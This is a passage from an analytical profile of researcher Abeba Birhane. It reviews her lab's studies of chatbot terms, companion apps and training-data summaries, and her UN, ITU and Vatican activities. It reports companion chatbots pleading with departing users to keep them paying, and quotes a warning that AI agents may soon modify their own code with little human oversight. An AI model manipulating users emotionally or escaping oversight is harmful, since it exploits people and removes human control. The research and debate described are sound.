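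The results also depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. The Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary news coverage, and the pooled figures mix two very different samples. Birhane and colleagues obscure the difference between them on the lab's website by describing all 100 articles as published around the negotiations and summits.

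A more basic difficulty is that many of the mechanisms are also normal parts of politics. The category "playing victim" covers companies that complain in public about unfair rules, but some rules are unfair, and the annotators did not have to judge whether a complaint was justified. A government that agrees with an industry's argument may have been persuaded rather than captured. The 249 instances are best read as reports of behaviour that could contribute to capture. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or how the mechanisms affected regulation, so their conclusion that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency has to rest on other evidence. The list is still useful to anyone investigating a particular law because it sets out what to look for.

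### The terms of AI services

The lab's other 2026 studies concern particular products, and their evidence is easier to check. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the contracts people accept when they use a chatbot are clear and fair to consumers in the EU. It covers 21 documents for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT, as they stood on 6 November 2025.

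They wrote a codebook of 59 questions, such as whether the company trains its models on what users type and which country's law applies. Two people answered the questions for each service. Their answers differed in 86 places, so they went back to the documents with a colleague experienced in legal terms to settle each one.

None of the companies promised any particular level of accuracy, performance or stability, even to paying customers. All of them reserved the right to change the service without notice and made the user solely responsible for the prompt and the answer. Five said they trained models on users' conversations unless the user opted out. Anthropic's terms allowed it to train on a conversation even after an opt-out if the user had clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Every company except DeepSeek prohibited customers from training models on the answers.

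Pandit and colleagues object most strongly to the rule on responsibility. The company chooses the training data, adds hidden instructions to each prompt and runs the filters, while a user who gets an unlawful answer can only reword the question. The argument is persuasive for accidental violations but weaker when someone deliberately uses a chatbot to produce illegal material. A fair contract would probably distinguish the two cases.

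The researchers describe most of the clauses as "potentially unfair", because a court or regulator would have to decide. But they call DeepSeek's insistence on Chinese law alone unfair under the EU directive on consumer contracts. Companies cannot rely on an unfair term against European consumers, so they may not be able to enforce everything they claim in these documents.

The study has no comparison group. Software companies have long disclaimed responsibility for defects, and Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these problems are probably widespread. They also left out advertising and any document that the terms did not incorporate. They therefore recorded no training clause for Google, although earlier researchers had found one in its privacy policy.

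### Companion apps

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined how these apps encourage attachment and spending. They started with a list of more than 130 apps and chose the five most widely used ones that met their criteria: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

One researcher followed a script on a factory-reset phone, creating an account, exploring the free features, then buying and cancelling a subscription. Colleagues annotated recordings of these sessions, with two people working separately on each app after a shared first round. Of their 575 annotations, 276 marked "dark patterns", designs that steer a user's choices or information for the company's benefit and at the user's expense. Another 171 marked anthropomorphism, where an app presented its character as human, for example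 by giving it feelings or a job.

Many of the dark patterns concerned money. Apps displayed a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross for declining, or waited until the user tried to open a feature to reveal that it cost money. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat. In Paradot, white skin tones for a character cost more than any others.

During the test, the researchers also told the chatbots that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky and Replika asked why. HiWaifu's character walked away, and Paradot produced a portrait with no text.

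The researchers considered these replies alongside other features, such as the avatar that Replika displays behind its subscription page and the "relationship" levels that users can earn in three of the apps. They concluded that the companies use simulated relationships to keep people engaged and paying.

The researchers then compared this finding with the law, asking whether these designs might fall under the EU AI Act's ban on some purposefully manipulative techniques. They urged lawmakers to cover AI companions in the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law. They also recommended classifying services with a significant potential for forming relationships as "high-risk" under the AI Act, which would bring stricter duties. The lab also published a separate policy brief on companions.

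The recordings are good evidence of what the apps displayed, but the researchers sent only one farewell message per app and did not measure any effect on users. The AI Act's ban applies only where manipulation distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Rauh and colleagues rely on other people's research for evidence of such distortion and harm. Their demands about hidden prices and obstacles to cancellation need much less evidence, since consumer law already covers these practices and a screenshot may be enough to start an investigation.

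They also checked their findings against 13,984 reviews in Google's app store. For each behaviour, they retrieved the 20 reviews most similar to a description of it and counted how many described that behaviour. The results confirm that some customers noticed the same problems, but they don't show how common the complaints were, because the researchers counted only among the reviews most likely to match.

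All five walk-throughs date from November 2025 and show a new user's first encounters with the apps. The account holder was registered as male and had asked to chat with female characters, which may have affected how much sexual content appeared. Comparisons between apps are rough because an app with more screens gives annotators more to record.

### Training-data summaries under the AI Act

Birhane's dataset audits had depended on developers making their data public. Most large developers don't publish theirs, but the AI Act now requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

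*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade these summaries. Gahntz works at Mozilla, and Birhane is not an author. The researchers divided the official template into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gives a contact address. On each check, a summary earns 1 point for sufficient information, 0.5 for partly sufficient and 0 for insufficient, and the checks they considered most important carry more weight. They averaged the results into one score for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

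In January 2026 they searched model repositories, company websites and technical reports. They found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They could grade only four published summaries and a similar document that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
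| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft received low marks for a document it had not labelled as the required summary, and the later deadline applies to Phi-4 because the company released it before August 2025. The more serious finding is that the six big developers had published no summaries. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required.

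A high grade means the developer filled in the template well. The graders could not compare the summary with the training data, so a carefully written false statement might score highly. Bria had an easier task than most because it reported using only licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little detail. One person scored the summaries and a second checked the scores, a weaker safeguard than the separate annotation in the lab's other studies.

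### Political aims and practical results

The lab says it wants to "challenge and dismantle harmful technologies". A critic could object that researchers with this aim will choose targets they already consider harmful and look only for faults. The companion study gives this objection some support, because its template had sections for manipulation, stereotypes and technical failures but none for benefits, such as relief from loneliness. A regulator deciding whether to restrict these apps would need to know about their benefits as well as their faults.

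Political aims do not make a measurement wrong, though, and the lab publishes much of what a sceptic would need to check its work. It has released its codebooks and annotation templates, and it has online repositories for the studies of terms and training summaries. A sceptic can open a contract and see whether a clause is there. The capture study is harder to check this way because its labels required much more interpretation. Publishing a codebook also cannot correct for questions that the researchers chose not to ask.

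The lab's funding raises a similar issue. In the capture study, Birhane and colleagues warn that companies influence research by paying for it, and the same reasoning applies to foundations with their own views on technology policy. A lab that depends on grants has a reason to choose subjects its funders care about. There is no evidence that a funder has altered a result, and none of the funders the lab lists is an AI developer. The lab has also criticised governments, including Britain's, while accepting British government money for the companion study.

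The MacArthur Foundation's profile of the lab quotes Zeerak Talat of the University of Edinburgh, who calls the lab's work important. Talat co-authored the capture study, so this praise is weak evidence of the lab's quality. Peer review is somewhat better evidence, and the studies of capture, terms and training summaries all passed it for the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a leading venue for research on the social effects of computing.

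Blankvoort and colleagues asked the four providers that had published summaries to discuss the results. Only the team behind Apertus, which had the best marks, had replied by the time they wrote the paper. Its representatives agreed with the problems the researchers had identified and said they would take them into account in the next summary.

Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI changed some of their terms or policies after Pandit and colleagues finished their analysis in November 2025. The researchers do not claim to have caused the changes, and they say several of the main problems remain. They submitted their preliminary findings to the European Commission's consultation on the Digital Fairness Act. No regulator is publicly known to have based a decision on the lab's work. The audit of 80 Million Tiny Images had brought quicker results, but a few academics controlled that dataset and could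 withdraw it themselves.

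## Advisory roles, public disputes and honours

Birhane's most prominent advisory appointment was to the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which the UN Secretary-General convened for 12 months from 26 October 2023. Its members had to analyse how countries might govern AI together and make recommendations, but they had no power to make rules.

### The UN advisory body

Sources differ on the body's size. Mozilla Foundation (2023) announced that Birhane was one of 32 experts, while Trinity College Dublin gave the number as 38. The UN's official list, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), has 39 names, including Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, whom Trinity's count probably leaves out. According to the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN chose the members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations.

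Five of the 39 worked for technology companies. One of them, James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, co-chaired the body with Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. The other four were Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Mira Murati of OpenAI, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face. Most of the rest were academics and government officials. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, was also a member.

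When she joined, Birhane said people talking about AI almost always overemphasise "abstract potential and future benefits" and neglect harm that is already happening. She added that a handful of corporations benefit while people at the margins of society often bear the harm, and promised to keep these questions in the discussion.

The members met in New York, Geneva and Singapore, and consulted more than 2,000 people. They published their final report, the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), on 19 September 2024. They had compared seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 countries to none. They made seven recommendations:

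| Recommendation | Purpose |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year to share good practice and discuss serious incidents |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and technical standards, and find gaps |
| Capacity development network | Offer training, computing power and data through linked centres |
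| Global fund | Help countries that cannot otherwise obtain these resources |
| Global data framework | Agree principles for the origin and use of training data |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support and coordinate the other six |

Three days later heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement that included commitments to the panel and the dialogue. Both existed by July 2026, when Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunications agency, gave a speech in Geneva. She said that leaders from more than 160 countries had just finished the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting, and that the panel had presented its first evidence (Bogdan-Martin, 2026, *Together for AI for Good*). She also described her agency's work on standards for AI agents and a training coalition with more than 200 courses. These are the agency's own projects. They overlap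 with the third and fourth recommendations but fall short of the exchange and network that the advisers had proposed.

The panel can inform governments and the dialogue lets them talk, but neither can make a company do anything. The advisers had complained that compliance "often rests on voluntarism". They discussed stronger institutions that could monitor, verify and enforce rules, but deferred these until the risks might be more acute.

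Little is known of Birhane's part in the report. The members issued it as a "majority consensus" and did not expect anyone to endorse every point, so her name on it does not show that she agreed with any particular recommendation. The proposal on the origin of training data is close to the subject of her audits, but several other members also worked on data and its regulation.

Birhane also joined the AI Advisory Council, whose members the Irish government named in January 2024 to advise it on AI policy. That council also issues its advice collectively.

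### The AI for Good keynote

AI for Good is an annual summit in Geneva run by Bogdan-Martin's agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Birhane says the organisers invited her every year to join a panel or an informal on-stage conversation, and that she declined. In 2025 they offered her a keynote and she accepted. She titled the talk "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". Technosolutionism is the habit of treating social problems as if technology could solve them.

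Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, recounts that she sent the organisers an abstract more than a month before her talk and her slides a week before. On 8 July, two hours before the talk, they told her it needed substantial changes. She could either give up her slides and hold an on-stage conversation, or remove the material they objected to.

They went through the slides together. Birhane took out every mention of Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She also removed a slide linking Meta to illegal data downloads, as she told Goudarzi (2025) in *AI for good, with caveats*, an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

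Birhane refused to remove a slide that called for "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers said she could keep it if she added hundreds of other logos, so that it did not incriminate those companies in particular. When she would not, they told her to withdraw, but they changed their minds about ten minutes later. She suspects they were worried because another speaker had suggested she talk to *The New York Times*.

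The ITU told Coda Story, a news site that published a shortened version of Birhane's account, that all speakers were welcome to share their personal views on technology's role in society. The ITU did not deny demanding the cuts. Birhane told the site that nobody from the ITU had contacted her or apologised. She later said on the podcast Computer Says Maybe that Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, was speaking after her and had witnessed the episode.

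Most of the details come from Birhane, but she published both versions of her slides, so anyone can see what changed. The organisers' motives are less certain. A UN agency answers to its member states and may not want a keynote speaker to accuse one of them of genocide, but that would not explain the objection to the logos. Birhane says the companies were sponsors and concludes that the ITU was protecting business. The offer to let her add more logos is consistent with this, but also with a reluctance to let a speaker make such a grave accusation against only five firms. There is no public evidence that a sponsor asked for the changes.

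Despite the cuts, Birhane named Microsoft and Google on stage and accused them of working with governments that enable war crimes, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025). The official video is missing the first five or six minutes, and she says the organisers did not explain why.

Birhane spent the rest of the keynote on AI systems themselves, arguing that bias enters at every stage of their development, including the stage meant to remove offensive material. Google filtered C4, a huge text dataset, with a list of more than 400 banned words, and auditors found that this had disproportionately removed writing by African Americans and by gay and transgender people. She said that using such systems to solve historical and political problems was like "building with rotting wood and expecting a palace".

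One of her examples was Smart Check, Amsterdam's program for assessing welfare applications. Its developers left out names, ages, nationalities and postal areas, scored applicants on only 15 criteria, and invited outside criticism, but the city still had to halt it. Birhane takes this as evidence that careful design cannot overcome a fundamentally social problem. The case is a good warning to other cities, but one failed program cannot show that every welfare algorithm will fail. The city's decision to stop also looks like the kind of accountability she asks for.

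She ended by demanding that the UN stop working with companies that have contracts with governments enabling war crimes, and that lawmakers regulate large cloud services as "dual use", a label for goods with both civilian and military uses.

Afterwards Birhane counted the speakers on the summit's main stage. Of 82 people, 37 came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society organisations. Industry's share, slightly under half, was much larger than on the UN advisory body, where it had about one seat in eight.

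The count supports Birhane's complaint about who gets to define "good" at the summit. Her further claim on the podcast that technology companies have "completely captured" the ITU would need evidence about the ITU's decisions as well as its speakers. Others share the milder complaint. ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), signed by individuals and civil society organisations, welcomes the ITU's leadership on AI but asks for meaningful participation in its new AI for Good commission.

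Later in 2025 Mozilla invited Birhane to give the uncensored talk at its annual festival, MozFest. She said she felt like herself there. In Geneva she had been shaking, and her speech had come out "a bit incoherent" because she had to watch her words. She told the podcast that, looking back, she would have refused to give the censored version.

### The Vatican declaration

In September 2025, at the World Meeting on Human Fraternity in Rome, Birhane worked with several of the best-known people warning that humans could lose control of AI. AI was one of 15 subjects discussed at the meeting, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025).

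*Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) lists Birhane among its 18 drafters. Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025) names Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, among the participants. Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari took part online, according to *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (LeggeZero, 2025), a newsletter account by one of the drafters. Birhane sat at the table in the Vatican with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

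Their declaration, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, asked governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public clearly consents. It also opposed legal rights for AI systems and called for independent testing before release and throughout a system's life. To enforce such limits, it proposed a binding international treaty and an oversight institution with real powers.

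Other passages are closer to Birhane's usual concerns. The drafters wrote that AI is already widening inequalities, concentrating power and damaging the environment. They asked scientists and policymakers to listen to data workers and to the communities harmed by AI. LeggeZero describes heated discussions, including a debate over the meaning of "superintelligence", but doesn't report who took which side, so it is uncertain whether she was responsible for these passages.

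Some of the demands are sweeping. For example, the drafters wanted to ban AI from making life-or-death decisions in healthcare, which could rule out an automated device that has to act before a doctor can reach the patient. They did not say how a treaty would handle such cases.

They addressed the appeal first of all to Pope Leo XIV. Georgetown University's *Pope Leo XIV Laid Out His Vision for AI* reports that in May 2026 he presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on human dignity in the age of AI. According to LeggeZero, he had announced the encyclical before the group began work, so the appeal did not prompt it.

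### Artificial general intelligence and extinction

Birhane stated her view of general-purpose AI most clearly in the interview with Goudarzi: "Larger, bigger scale general AI has to go." She would replace it with small models, each built for a particular purpose and managed with a small community, and would remove AI's "capitalist drives".

She gave her reasons while discussing generative AI, which produces text and images. She said that data centres use too much energy and water, and that companies take people's data without asking, pay very little to the workers who label it, and release these systems with far less testing than a toaster has to pass. These objections concern how companies build AI now. She made no prediction about whether a machine could one day match a person at every task.

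Birhane did not discuss human extinction in either that interview or the podcast. Her 2023 complaint about abstract talk concerned promised benefits, and extending it to predictions of catastrophe would be the reader's inference. Her part in the Vatican declaration doesn't show whether she expects extinction either, because someone can oppose superintelligence for concentrating power without expecting it to kill everyone.

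Among those who do give such warnings, Hinton estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction within three decades, according to Fortune (2026), and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sees a 25 per cent chance that things will go "really, really badly". These are personal judgements, since there are no earlier cases from which to calculate a rate.

Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive, is more cautious about numbers. In 2023 she signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She told Fortune that the chance is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess, but she thought it would be irresponsible not to talk about it. I find this a reasonable answer to anyone who would drop the subject because it is speculative, since even a small chance of so large a loss deserves some work. Governments would still have to decide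 how to divide their attention between that work and the harm Birhane documents.

The UN advisers heard from people who feared extinction and from people who expected boundless benefits. They could not tell which future was more likely and decided to concentrate on the near term. The Vatican drafters covered both present harm and superintelligence in the same document.

Some measures would serve both causes. Tegmark told Religion News Service that even a new pasta dish needs a safety check before anyone can sell it, much the same argument as Birhane's about the toaster. Her proposal to abandon large general models would go further than the declaration's conditional ban. But success would mean different things for the two causes. Birhane would still see a small program that wrongly cuts off people's benefits as a serious failure, though it poses no threat to humanity. Hinton would still be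 alarmed by a vast model if nobody could control it, even if its data workers were well paid and its electricity was clean.

The question of whether humans can control AI has also become more concrete since 2023. At the 2026 AI for Good summit, Bogdan-Martin said that AI agents may soon be able to edit their own code and build other agents with little or no human oversight. She also mentioned the warning that the next AI system could be the last that humans can control.

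### Honours

Most biographies of Birhane mention her place on the first TIME100 AI list, which *TIME* magazine published in September 2023 to recognise influential people in AI. Jacobs (2023), in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, explains that editors and reporters spent months collecting recommendations from dozens of sources, then narrowed hundreds of nominations to 100 people. They looked for industry leaders, people outside the companies who were grappling with ethical questions, and innovators using AI to address social problems.

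*TIME*'s editors chose the list using their own judgement, and including someone did not mean that the magazine agreed with their views. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was also on it. Birhane told Trinity College Dublin at the time that the noise around AI made it hard to tell hype from reality. She thought the growing number of lawsuits over data harvesting could lead to more responsible handling of data.

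Birhane has won three prizes for particular papers, all shared with co-authors. The Black in AI workshop, held alongside the NeurIPS conference, gave its 2019 best paper award to her paper with Cummins on relational ethics. In 2022 the FAccT conference gave a distinguished paper award to the study of values in machine-learning research. The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists both awards. In 2024 SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, gave a prize to *AI Auditing*, which examines why only some audits lead to accountability. These prizes are better evidence of the quality of her research than the TIME list, because specialists awarded them for work they could examine in detail.

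The technology news site VentureBeat gave her an award for innovation in computer vision in 2020, the year of the Tiny Images audit. Her doctoral thesis earned the 2022 Director's Prize from Lero, the software research centre.
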